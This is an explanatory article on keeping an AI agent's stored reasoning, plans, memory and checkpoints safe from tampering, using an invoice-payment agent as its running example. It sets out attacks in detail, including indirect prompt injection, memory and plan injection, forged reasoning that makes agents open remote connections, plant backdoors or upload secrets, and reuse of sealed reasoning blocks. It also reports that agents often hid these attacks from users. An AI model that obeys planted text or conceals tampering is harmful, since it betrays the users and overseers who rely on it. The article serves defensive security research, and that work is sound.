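# Protecting the Integrity of Intermediate Reasoning State in Multi-Step AI Agents

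## What an agent keeps between steps and what it means to protect it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has finished. Ordinary software around the model, called the host program, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores the results. The model keeps nothing between model calls, so anything that step nine needs from step two must be stored as text or data. This stored material is the agent's intermediate state, which consists of its reasoning, plan, memories, tool results and saved copies of its progress. Someone who can alter this state can change what the agent does without touching the model or the user's request.

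A company might pay its suppliers through an agent. A printing firm, Hallam Print, emails an invoice for €4,800. The agent reads the invoice, checks the bank account on it against the company's supplier register, asks a finance manager for approval, sends the payment, and notes what it did so that it can process next month's invoice faster. The agent keeps some information from each of these steps.

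### The state, item by item

| State | In the invoice example | Where it lives | Who can write to it | When it comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | The invoice text; the register's answer | Message history, in the host program's memory or on disk | The tools, and whoever supplies their content | At later steps of the same task |
| Reasoning trace (text the model writes while working out its next step) | A remark that the account matches and approval comes next | Message history, with some providers in encrypted form | The model; anyone who can edit the history, unless the provider checks it | At the next step, often in later turns too |
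| Plan | A to-do list of five items | A file or a field in the host program | The model; anyone with access to that file or field | After each step |
| Persistent memory | A note on Hallam's bank account | A database or files that outlast the session | The model, the host program, permitted tools | In a later session, when a search finds the entry relevant |
| Checkpoint (a saved copy of progress) | Everything so far, while the manager decides | A file or database | The host program; anyone with access to the storage | When the agent resumes after a pause or crash |
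| KV cache (numbers the model has already computed for the text so far) | Nothing a person could read | Memory of the machine that runs the model | The serving software; faulty or disturbed hardware | At every new word the model produces |

The simplest way to keep state between steps takes little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype whose memory is a list with one entry per turn of the loop: the turn's number, the tool and its arguments, and the output. The host program uses the list to build each new request and to keep the agent from repeating an action. Ark holds the list in main memory and starts every run with it empty. Other agents store much more. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found a range from no persistence through session memory and files to databases. Only three projects (4.3%) relied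 mainly on the model's input window.

Agents also differ in what they do with old history. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) studies the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. One of them, OpenHands, never overwrites its event log and computes what the model sees from that log. Another, Aider, replaces older messages with a summary, so its message list no longer holds the originals. Replacing a long history with a model-written summary is called compaction, and most long-running agents need some form of it. Of the 13, only Gemini CLI checks its summaries, using an extra model turn to look for lost information. Because this check targets omissions, it would presumably miss a false statement that the summary accurately carried over from the history.

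Hosts keep the reasoning trace because it improves performance. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that models gained about 2–5% on a multi-turn tool-use test when they could see their earlier reasoning. If the trace is plain text in the message history, anyone who can edit the history can forge the model's reasoning. Some providers partly prevent this. As Anthropic's *Thinking* explains, the Claude API returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form. The host program stores the encrypted block and sends it back unchanged, and the API verifies that Claude generated it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, on recent models the API also ties each block to the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message, and the request can fail if any of these has changed.

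Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* gives the purpose of this check as stopping distillation (the training of another model on Claude's reasoning) rather than protecting agents. On four of the six models the article covers, the check applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Where it does apply, a host program would still get an error if someone had edited an old tool result that came before a reasoning block. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a similar encrypted "save state" for Gemini. It also documents a value that developers can send in place of a signature to skip validation, meant as a last resort for tool calls that Gemini did not generate. A third party therefore cannot rely on signatures alone to confirm that every call in a stored history came from Gemini.

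A plan can be a separate object or just part of the history. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the plan among the things the host program tracks, along with pending tool calls and facts the agent has established, such as the user's time zone. The web agent Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of subtasks, rereads the list after every step and adjusts it. If someone deletes "ask for approval" from the invoice agent's list, the agent may well pay without asking.

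Of the state an agent keeps, persistent memory can influence its actions for the longest time. The agent may retrieve the note about Hallam weeks later, in a session that no longer contains the invoice behind it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored preference can silently set the default arguments of a tool call, and it counts permissions, credentials and trigger conditions as the same kind of state. Of the 435 works on persistent agents coded in the paper, 160 deal with how stored items change and only 72 with what entitles an item to influence an action.

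Checkpoints matter most when an agent waits. The finance manager may take two days to answer, and the invoice agent then resumes from whatever the file contains. Agentless, one of the agents in *Inside the Scaffold*, passes work between stages through files on disk. When it resumes, it can skip any task that already appears in the output file, so the file's contents can determine which tasks get done.

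The KV cache differs from the other state an agent keeps. For each word or word fragment of its input, a transformer model computes "key" and "value" vectors at every layer. The serving software stores these vectors in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word, and it often reuses them when the next request starts with the same text. If a number in the cache is changed, every stored message stays intact, so a review of the logs would find nothing wrong.

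### Why this state is harder to protect than a program's

Ordinary software keeps data and instructions apart. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, and a well-written database query passes the user's values separately from the command. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that agents lose this boundary because natural language serves as input data, control logic and communication protocol. For example, an invoice and the company's payment rules reach the model as text in the same input. Providers label the parts of that input, and Anthropic advises developers to put files only in tool results if the user would not expect Claude to trust them. But no hardware enforces these labels, so the model has to learn to respect them.

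This is what makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that someone wrote to make it act against its user's wishes. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, give a compact notation for it. At each step the agent acts on a context

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's prompt, d is external data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge including the system prompt, and h is the stored history. An attack adds a limited amount of text δ to one component. In direct prompt injection the text goes into p. In indirect prompt injection, the usual danger for agents, it goes into the external data:

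c* = (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h)

Memory injection changes h instead, and plan injection changes a stored plan, which some agents add as a fifth component. The notation also covers content that moves from one component to another. The agent may record what it reads as d, which then becomes part of h. A hostile sentence in Hallam's March invoice could reappear in April as the agent's own memory.

The agent thus rewrites its own state, and an error can become entrenched in the process. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks on consolidation, the step that compresses short-term experience into lasting beliefs, through which a false premise becomes something the agent treats as fact. The model also cannot be counted on to notice tampering. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the AI company MiniMax, describes training agent models on single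 pairs of state and action, so the model need not know whether its current context came from an append, a truncation or a complete rewrite of the history. This lets the method work with any host program, but it gives the model no particular incentive to check where its context came from.

In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that engineers cannot fully specify an agent's acceptable behaviour in advance, because the agent assembles its behaviour at run time from model outputs, retrieved text and memory. Testing before release therefore reveals less about how an agent will behave than it does for ordinary software.

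### Five meanings of integrity

In everyday security, integrity means that nobody has altered the data. For an agent's state, the word can mean at least five things, and a protection that provides one may not help with another.

- Unaltered bytes: the data is exactly what its writer stored. This fails if someone edits the account number in the memory database.
- Known author: it is possible to establish who wrote the data. This fails if a plugin can store an approval under the finance manager's name.
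- Freshness: the data is the current version and not an old valid copy put back. If someone restores the checkpoint from just before the payment, the agent may pay Hallam twice, although every byte in the file is genuine.
- No unauthorised influence from untrusted sources: outsiders have not shaped the data in ways the user never allowed. The invoice may determine the amount that the agent puts before the manager. It may not determine whether the agent asks the manager.
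- Truth: the content is correct. The account really belongs to Hallam Print.

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in Hallam's name with a different account number and text falsely stating that the company has already confirmed the change. The model then writes to memory that Hallam has a new, verified account. The host program tags the entry with its secret key and stores it. In April the agent retrieves the entry. Nobody has altered it, the company's own agent wrote it, and it is the latest entry on Hallam. But its content came from the fraudster, so the money will go to the fraudster.

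An outsider can also influence a memory without making it false, as when the real Hallam writes to say that it has changed banks. A memory can become false without any outside influence if the model miscopies a digit. A system that tracks where data came from may therefore flag the genuine letter and miss the copying error, which a comparison with the bank's own records could catch.

*SPA* (2026), a design for securing agents that retain results across user requests, divides influence further. Planning integrity means that an attacker cannot make the plan deviate from the user's task. Execution integrity means that an attacker cannot supply the values that a sensitive action depends on while the plan still looks valid. The fraudulent invoice can change only the account number, while the agent still reads, checks, asks, pays and notes in that order. Control-flow integrity, a rule that permits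 only certain sequences of tool calls, would not prevent this because the sequence is unchanged. *SPA* also applies the same restrictions to stored results as to fresh tool outputs, since hostile text can have no effect until a later request makes it usable.

### Who the attacker might be

The weakest attacker can only write material that the agent reads, such as an invoice, a web page, or a comment on a software project. This attacker has no password and no access to the company's machines, and can change the agent's memory only by getting the agent to write to it. It is easy to get into this position, and any supplier with the right email address is already in it.

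A compromised plugin is better placed to do harm because the company has authorised it. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Chen and colleagues note that public registries hold tens of thousands of MCP servers, written by independent and possibly untrusted parties. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) cites 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities related to MCP in 2025. If the plugin that looks up the supplier register is hostile, the agent gets the wrong answer even if it checks the invoice carefully. A plugin with permission to write memories can also store false ones under its own valid identity.

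Someone with write access to storage can edit or delete the history, plan, memories and checkpoints directly, or restore old versions. Patlan and colleagues list ordinary ways to get this access: unprotected files on the user's device, third-party cloud services that hold the context, and compromised browser extensions. They also cite a publicly accessible database of the AI company DeepSeek that exposed chat contexts and access keys. Defences aimed at hostile web pages may not help here. When Patlan and colleagues marked web content as data and added safety rules to the system prompts of two web agents, the agents rejected malicious instructions from web pages. Attacks that altered the stored context still worked, and plan injections succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt-based attacks. The experiment didn't test how easily an attacker could get access to the stored context,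 because the researchers edited it themselves.

A co-tenant is another customer whose software runs on the same physical machine. A malicious co-tenant cannot normally read or write the agent's files, but might disturb neighbouring memory cells and flip bits in the model's weights or KV cache. This gives the attacker far less control over the outcome than writing text that the agent reads, but text filters will not detect the attack.

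### The basic cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same value. If the host program hashes a checkpoint and keeps the hash where the attacker cannot write, it can detect any later change by hashing the checkpoint again and comparing the two values. The hash needs this protection because an attacker who can replace both the checkpoint and its hash escapes detection.

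A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap by mixing a secret key into the computation, so only someone who holds the key can produce a valid tag. The most common kind of MAC is HMAC, which builds the tag from a hash function. Checking a tag requires the same key, however, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. If the agent and the finance manager share a key, a valid tag doesn't show which of them approved the payment.

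To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. If the manager has their own private key, they can sign approvals that the agent can check but cannot forge.

A hash chain protects a sequence. Each link is the hash of the previous link together with the new entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Changing, removing or reordering an entry changes every later link, but cutting entries off the end leaves a valid, shorter chain. The company can notice the missing payment record only if it kept the latest link somewhere else. Checking freshness generally requires some outside record of what came later, because a valid old copy shows no sign of being out of date.

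A Merkle log arranges its entries as the leaves of a tree in which every parent is the hash of its children, so the single value at the root commits to the whole log. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, and a similarly short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without rewriting it. An auditor who saves only the root values can use these proofs to check that the log's keeper hasn't changed past entries.

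All of these depend on who holds the keys and what they will sign. In *MemLineage* (2026), a design for signed agent memory, the host program holds keys for the user, the agent and any tool with permission to write. Keeping those keys safe is the job of the trusted base, the components that must be sound for the protection to hold. Anyone who takes over the host program can sign as any of these parties. The fraudster with the fake invoice doesn't need a key, because the host program will sign the agent's mistaken note as readily as a correct one.

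## Forged text in the model's own reasoning

Training teaches a model to treat its own reasoning as work already done and to build the next step on it, whereas it treats a tool result as material to use and a user's message as a request to consider. Suppose the fraudster adds a passage to the invoice, written like the agent's private notes, in which Hallam's new account has already passed its check. If the agent mistakes the passage for its own reasoning, it may skip the check. The fraudster doesn't need access to the company's storage, because the agent receives the passage in an ordinary tool result.

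### Why style can outweigh a label

Providers tag each part of a model's input as the system prompt, the user's message, the model's reasoning, its reply or a tool result. Developers rely on these tags to rank the parts by authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer who wrote a passage largely from its style and do not reliably go by the tags. On their account, a passage written in the style of a trusted role gains that role's authority. They call this role confusion.

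The researchers tested this by attaching fabricated reasoning to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests when these came alone or with standard jailbreaks. With fabricated reasoning attached, the two open-weight gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17–52%. The researchers then asked an agent to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. When the command was written as if it came from the user, it worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning in favour of the upload, the rate rose to 56–70% on every model.

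The success of the forgeries depended far more on their phrasing than on the quality of their arguments. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when a second model reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing phrases typical of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues also looked for role confusion inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. It gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags,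 and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The internal signal that marks text as the model's own reasoning therefore followed the style of the text, even when the tag contradicted it.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when this classifier measured the least confusion to 70% when it measured the most. This is a correlation, and text that imitates a role well may also persuade for other reasons. The rewording experiment is better evidence of cause because it kept the argument the same.

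### The thought-injection experiments

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, November 2026) tested the same weakness on newer open-weight models with real tools. The researchers use the term "thought injection" for untrusted text that imitates a model's reasoning. They asked an agent to summarise a business document on an isolated test network. Text hidden in the document was meant to make the agent either open a remote connection through which an outsider could read secrets on its machine, or copy a code repository, insert a backdoor and push the changed code back.

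For each goal, they used three versions of the hidden text. The first gave instructions in a user's voice and presented the task as a security exercise. The second used reasoning that the target model had produced when openly asked to do the task, and the third used another model's reasoning about the same task. They tried each version with and without thinking tags, the markers that normally enclose a model's reasoning. They ran every combination 50 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. Reviewers read every transcript and counted a success only if the agent completed the whole objective.

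| Style of the hidden text | MiniMax-M2.5, remote connection | MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | GLM-5.2, remote connection | GLM-5.2, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42% with tags, 8% without | 50% with tags, 10% without | 0% with tags, 0% without | 2% with tags, 0% without |
| GLM's reasoning | 20% with tags, 6% without | 14% with tags, 2% without | 16% with tags, 2% without | 0% with tags, 0% without |
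| A user's instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 400 runs with user-style text succeeded, so both models would have appeared safe in a test that used only ordinary prompt injections. GLM-5.2 was far more resistant than MiniMax-M2.5. Even forged text in its own style with tags succeeded in only 16% of runs on the first task. GLM-5.2 completed the backdoor task, which needs several correct tool calls in a row, in only one of 300 runs. A company that runs one of these models therefore learns little about its exposure from results on the other.

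The experiment does not fully separate style from content, as Illendula and colleagues acknowledge. Text copied from MiniMax's own reasoning also contains MiniMax's plan for the task, and the agent may have followed it partly because the steps suited it. The GLM-written text provides a partial check, since it contained another model's plan and still succeeded in 20% and 14% of MiniMax runs.

The large effect of tags on MiniMax is consistent with the finding of Ye and colleagues that style influences models more than tags do. The tags in their experiments were the genuine ones around the whole passage, which an attacker cannot change. The thinking tags in the hidden document were text that the attacker typed. They are one more imitation of the model's reasoning, and models differ in how much weight they give it. In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers sent 6,000 prompts with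 short forged thoughts to three open-weight models instructed to protect 150 fictional customer records. Adding thinking tags raised the share of runs that leaked data from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next it made no clear difference (11.8% without tags, 10.6% with them).

A host program can delete thinking tags from everything the agent reads. This takes little effort and would have prevented most of the successful attacks on MiniMax, but untagged text still worked in 8% and 10% of runs, and on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next deletion would not have helped. Illendula and colleagues add that deletion can make leaks harder to see, because a larger share of the remaining ones appear only in the reasoning. On Qwen3.8-27B, the number of runs that leaked only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 out of 1,000 without the tags. On GLM-5.3-Flash,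 the number fell from about 19 to 11, although their share of all leaks rose. A filter that scans only final replies would miss these leaks.

The user may not find out about the attack. When the hidden text had a user's voice, the agent nearly always warned about it in its reply. When the text had GLM's reasoning style, the agent did not mention it in 77–100% of runs, including runs where the attack failed. When it had MiniMax's style, GLM-5.2 did not mention it in 92% of remote-connection runs with tags and 22% without. Removing tags brought no such improvement for text in GLM's style. A finance manager who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice would often have no reason to look at the invoice more closely.

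The researchers suggest a classifier that flags documents written like the deployed model's reasoning. The rewording result gives some reason for optimism, since a forger who rewrites a passage to evade the classifier may also remove what made it effective. But the classifier would need to recognize each model's style, and it would probably also flag legitimate material, such as another agent's work log.

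### What models do with an altered trace

Someone with write access to storage can also edit the reasoning trace. The harm depends on whether the model can work out the right answer again.

The most reassuring evidence comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took correct reasoning traces from nine open-weight models, cut each trace at five points, altered it in one of seven ways, and let the same model continue. The alterations included harmless rewording, random characters, unrelated encyclopedia text, false facts and wrong steps. They sampled eight continuations of every altered trace and counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five were correct. Most models recovered almost every time, though small models recovered less often, and early alterations were harder to recover from. The two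 strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between one wrong step and the next.

Recovery usually began with a sentence questioning what had just come before. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording the whole trace preserved the content but removed the hesitations, which lowered the share to about 7%. Accuracy also dropped more consistently than after any other alteration. An attacker might therefore do some damage by making the trace sound more certain, without inserting any false statements.

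Tampering can raise a company's bill even if every answer is correct. After the researchers inserted unrelated text, the models' reasoning grew by between 53% and 665% on average, depending on the model. A company that pays by the token, the unit of text in which providers bill, would pay for that extra reasoning.

The models had already solved all of these problems unaided, so a model could detect a wrong step by redoing the calculation. The agent cannot derive Hallam's account number, however, so if the number in the trace differs from the one in the register, the agent can only discover the mistake by checking the register again.

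Even in arithmetic, models sometimes accept a forged result instead of recomputing it. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning traces and changed only digits in the end results. In one case they changed a single digit in the product of two large numbers, and DeepSeek-R1 adopted the altered product although it had already calculated the correct one. On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered result every time, OpenAI's o1 did so some of the time, and o3-mini resisted. Kimi and Doubao did no better when told that the text contained errors and that they should ignore it.

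This is a small study of models from early 2025. The altered text reached them in the prompt, labelled as their previous thought, whereas von Recum and colleagues placed it in the reasoning itself. That could explain part of the difference, and the position of the error could explain more. Later steps can contradict a wrong step in the middle, but a changed final figure is the answer the model was working toward, and no steps follow it. The models caught larger changes more easily, so a forger has reason to alter as little as possible.

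Newer closed models do better when the faulty work appears in the prompt. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school mathematics problems, each containing one wrong calculation. The smallest models lost up to 58 percentage points of accuracy. GPT 5.2 lost 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. These too are problems that a strong model can solve from scratch in a few lines.

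An experiment with agents comes closer to the invoice case. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which an agent may move only unlocked files. A background process sometimes reports that it has switched a file's lock but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent must work that out from the history. The researchers replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock. The agents acted on the substituted reasoning even though the full, correct history was still in the input. The two models they used, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, are small, and larger ones may check more. Still, the task is simple, and the models could have detected the swap by checking the history.

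### Whether models notice the edit

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models can tell that their reasoning has been changed, which would let a host program check for tampering by asking the model. The study used GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, and altered half of the traces. When the models were warned that an alteration was possible, their accuracy was mostly only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not measurably above it. Even with the entire second half of a trace missing, most results on two of the three question sets were no better than chance. Without a warning, the models performed at chance throughout.

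The researchers then told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked them to find it. Accuracy depended almost entirely on the kind of edit. When the inserted step was irrelevant to the problem, GPT-OSS found it in 42.5% of cases and Qwen in 89.5%, with the other two models in between. When a step had been deleted or paraphrased, all four models scored in the low single digits. An irrelevant step stands out in any text, so the high scores are little evidence of how well models would find tampering by someone who wants to go unnoticed. In a related test, the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the rest, and the models' accuracy at detecting a change fell well below chance.

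The models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. This is compatible with the thought-injection results, in which MiniMax was misled by injected text in its own style more often than by text in GLM's, because a familiar style can influence what a model does next without enabling it to report that something is foreign. Similarly, a model can write "wait", fix a wrong step and reach the right answer without being able to report that the trace was altered.

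Napa and colleagues could not test closed frontier models this way, because their APIs do not let customers write text into the model's reasoning and have the model continue from it. They expect these models to be better at detection, but that is a guess. For now, a host program that needs to know whether a trace has changed must check the stored data or have the provider check it.

### What a provider's seal proves

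Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do check for forged text in the reasoning their own models produce. OpenAI's API returns this reasoning in encrypted blocks, much like the Claude and Gemini blocks described earlier. This hides the reasoning from competitors and means the provider doesn't have to store every customer's conversations.

None of the three had published a detailed description of the cryptography by July 2026, so the best account comes from outsiders. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green examined blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that they use authenticated encryption. This method encrypts the text and adds a tag much like a message authentication code. It can also authenticate unencrypted data, called associated data. When Green changed any protected part of a block, the API rejected it. Anthropic calls the field that carries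 this material a signature, but Green found no sign of a digital signature in it. Unlike a digital signature, such a tag can be verified only by the provider, so the invoice company cannot show from its own archive that a block is genuine.

An accepted block shows that the provider's system produced exactly this reasoning at some point. It doesn't by itself show that the reasoning belongs to the conversation it now appears in. Suppose the agent correctly concluded in March that the account on Hallam's invoice matched the register. Someone with access to the stored history could place that block after the fraudulent April invoice. The seal would be intact and every word would come from the company's own agent, but the conclusion would be about an earlier invoice.

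Green found that the APIs accepted unmodified blocks from one session in another, even under a different customer's account, which suggests that each provider used a single key for all its customers. The transplanted reasoning also affected the model's output, at least occasionally. A number that the model had reasoned about in one session appeared unprompted in a session on another account. Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications in the reuse, though it might warn developers in its documentation.

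In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to Google in July 2026 and found that the seal authenticated a block's content but not the context in which it was used. Outsiders could therefore reuse blocks across sessions, accounts and often models, both to recover hidden reasoning and to deliver hostile instructions in sealed form. In one demonstration, an agent resumed a long work log containing such a block, followed the planted instruction and uploaded a file after every change. A text filter could not have caught the instruction, because the customer cannot read the block.

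The providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers' attacks stopped working. All three may now tie each block to its conversation, but a provider could also have blocked the attacks in a narrower way. Anthropic documents that its recent models tie blocks to conversations, with the limits on older accounts described earlier.

The remedy that Panfilov and colleagues propose is to include the preceding history in the calculation of the tag. In simplified form, if rₙ is the new reasoning block, m₁ to mₙ₋₁ are all earlier messages, and K is the provider's key, the provider would compute

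tagₙ = MAC_K(user ‖ session ‖ rₙ ‖ H(m₁ ‖ … ‖ mₙ₋₁))

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins pieces of data. When the block comes back, the provider repeats the calculation with the history it has received. The March block would fail in April because the messages before it are different. So would a genuine block in its proper place if someone had changed an earlier tool result.

This strictness causes trouble for legitimate use. Long-running agents replace old messages with summaries, users branch off from an earlier point in a conversation, and host programs switch to a cheaper model partway through. The first of these changes the history that the tag covers, and the other two need blocks to remain valid outside the exact setting that produced them. The researchers therefore also describe a looser version, in which each block carries a hash of its user, its session and the reasoning block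 before it:

cₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

The salts are extra values mixed into the hash, and the result goes into the next block's associated data. The provider would arrange a session's blocks in a Merkle tree and keep only the values at the top of the tree or its branches, so that it could still verify the order of the remaining blocks after old ones are dropped.

The looser version protects less. An attacker could replay an entire conversation from the beginning unless the provider remembers which blocks it has already accepted, which requires the storage the design was meant to avoid. The formula as written also doesn't cover the tool results between the reasoning blocks, so someone could change the account number in a stored register lookup and leave the chain valid. The strict version would prevent that change. For an agent that makes payments, the strict version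 seems worth the inconvenience, and the host program could start a fresh conversation whenever it needs to shorten the history.

No version of the seal stops thought injection through a document. The passage in the fraudster's invoice is ordinary text in a tool result and isn't presented as a sealed block. The strict tag would cover it along with everything else, and the model may still treat it as its own reasoning.

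### Discarding old reasoning

A host program can also discard old reasoning so that it doesn't have to protect it. The Qwen models' standard chat format already does this. The model reasons at every turn, and the format then removes earlier reasoning from the input. The agent loses information if that reasoning contains anything it has not written down elsewhere.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested how deleting an agent's reasoning affects its performance on long office, coding, security and web tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 80 tasks, deleting all reasoning after each step, while keeping actions and tool results, reduced token use by 63%, and the average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. Most of the rise came from the security tasks, where deleting a random 5% of the reasoning produced nearly the same gain, so the unmodified agent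 may simply have had a bad run on those tasks. The result still makes a large average loss unlikely for this agent.

Average scores can hide the points in a task where an agent needs its earlier reasoning. In a controlled test, researchers stopped agents partway through a task, changed only which reasoning was available, and let them continue. Agents scored 0.872 with the full history and the same with only the latest reasoning. Deleting only the latest reasoning reduced the score to 0.760, and deleting all of it reduced the score to 0.675. But once an agent had written the relevant code to disk, the score stayed at 0.759 when its reasoning was cleared. The sensible policy would be to keep the most recent reasoning until its result is in a file or a tool output, and then delete it.

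The file-lock experiments of Mouseli and Moayedi support the same conclusion, but keeping earlier reasoning helped less in short episodes than in long ones. In episodes of eight turns, Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason at all. When it reasoned at every turn, the rate was at most 2.3%, and keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. In episodes of sixteen turns, the agent broke the rule in 4.6% of attempts when the host program discarded old reasoning and in 1.7% when the program kept it. This fits the modest gain from visible earlier reasoning in the tool-use test mentioned in the previous section.

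Even without an attacker, genuine and unaltered notes can do harm when they are out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the background process then locked it. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its notes in the input and in 10 without them. An agent that reasons afresh before each payment is less exposed to this problem, although the model moved the file in 21 cases even with fresh reasoning.

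Neither study included an attacker, so the security benefit of discarding old reasoning is inferred from what remains in storage. An attacker who can edit the stored history has no old reasoning to alter or transplant, but can still alter tool results and any files where the agent saved its conclusions before discarding the reasoning behind them. A forged thought can also outlast the deletion if the agent has recorded the thought's conclusion in a compaction summary or persistent memory. Discarding also doesn't protect the first step after the agent reads the invoice. In the thought-injection runs, the agents opened the remote connection or pushed the backdoor during the same task in which they read the document, before any old reasoning would have mattered.

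## Fixing the order of actions before untrusted data is read

Forged reasoning in an invoice does damage only when the agent acts on it. The host program can't reliably prevent the text from misleading the model, but it runs the tool calls, so it can refuse any that don't belong in the task. To do that, it needs a list of the calls that do belong, completed before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written.

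### A rule from ordinary software

Many attacks on programs overwrite memory so that the processor jumps to instructions of the attacker's choice. To counter this, *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposes that a running program may only follow paths in a graph derived beforehand. Each node in the graph is a block of the program's code, and each edge is a jump that the program may legitimately make.

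Most jumps always go to the same place, so a tool can check them once, before the program starts. The program computes the other destinations as it runs. To check those, the researchers' tool writes a numeric label at every legitimate destination and inserts a few instructions before every computed jump. These instructions compare the label at the destination with the expected one and stop the program if the labels differ. With these checks, standard test programs took 16% longer on average.

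The rule holds even against an attacker who can change all of the program's data at any moment, provided that the labels occur nowhere else in the code, the processor cannot execute data as code, and nobody can overwrite the code. The labels and checks are part of the code, so an attacker who could overwrite it could remove a check.

Each element has a counterpart in an agent:

| In a program | In an agent | In the invoice example |
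|---|---|---|
| Graph of allowed jumps | Plan of allowed tool calls | Read, look up, ask, pay, note |
| Computed jump | Tool call that the model proposes | A request to send €4,800 |
| Label check before the jump | Check by the host program before it runs the call | The host program confirms that approval came first |
| Code that nobody can overwrite | Plan store that neither the model nor outside text can change | A record that only the host program can write |

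*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) precisely defines control-flow integrity for agents. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, based on the results those calls return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can act only within such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

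Abadi and colleagues could extract the graph from an existing program, but an agent's task may arrive as a single sentence, in which case a person or a model has to write the graph.

### The invoice agent's graph

A company that pays all its suppliers in the same way can have a developer write the graph once, by hand.

| After this step | The agent may | On condition that |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read the invoice | |
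| Read the invoice | Look up the supplier in the register | |
| Look up the supplier | Ask the manager for approval | The two account numbers are equal |
| Look up the supplier | Report a mismatch and stop | The two account numbers differ |
| Ask for approval | Send the payment | The manager approved |
| Ask for approval | Write a note and stop | The manager refused |
| Send the payment | Write a note and stop | |

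If E is the set of transitions in the table and g is the condition attached to each, the host program runs a proposed call aₜ₊₁ after the call aₜ only if

(aₜ, aₜ₊₁) ∈ E and g(aₜ, aₜ₊₁) is true.

Suppose the invoice contains forged reasoning in which the manager has already approved the payment. The model acts on it and proposes the payment straight after the register lookup. The table has no transition from lookup to payment, so the host program blocks the payment. The host program doesn't read the invoice, so even a more convincing forgery wouldn't change the result.

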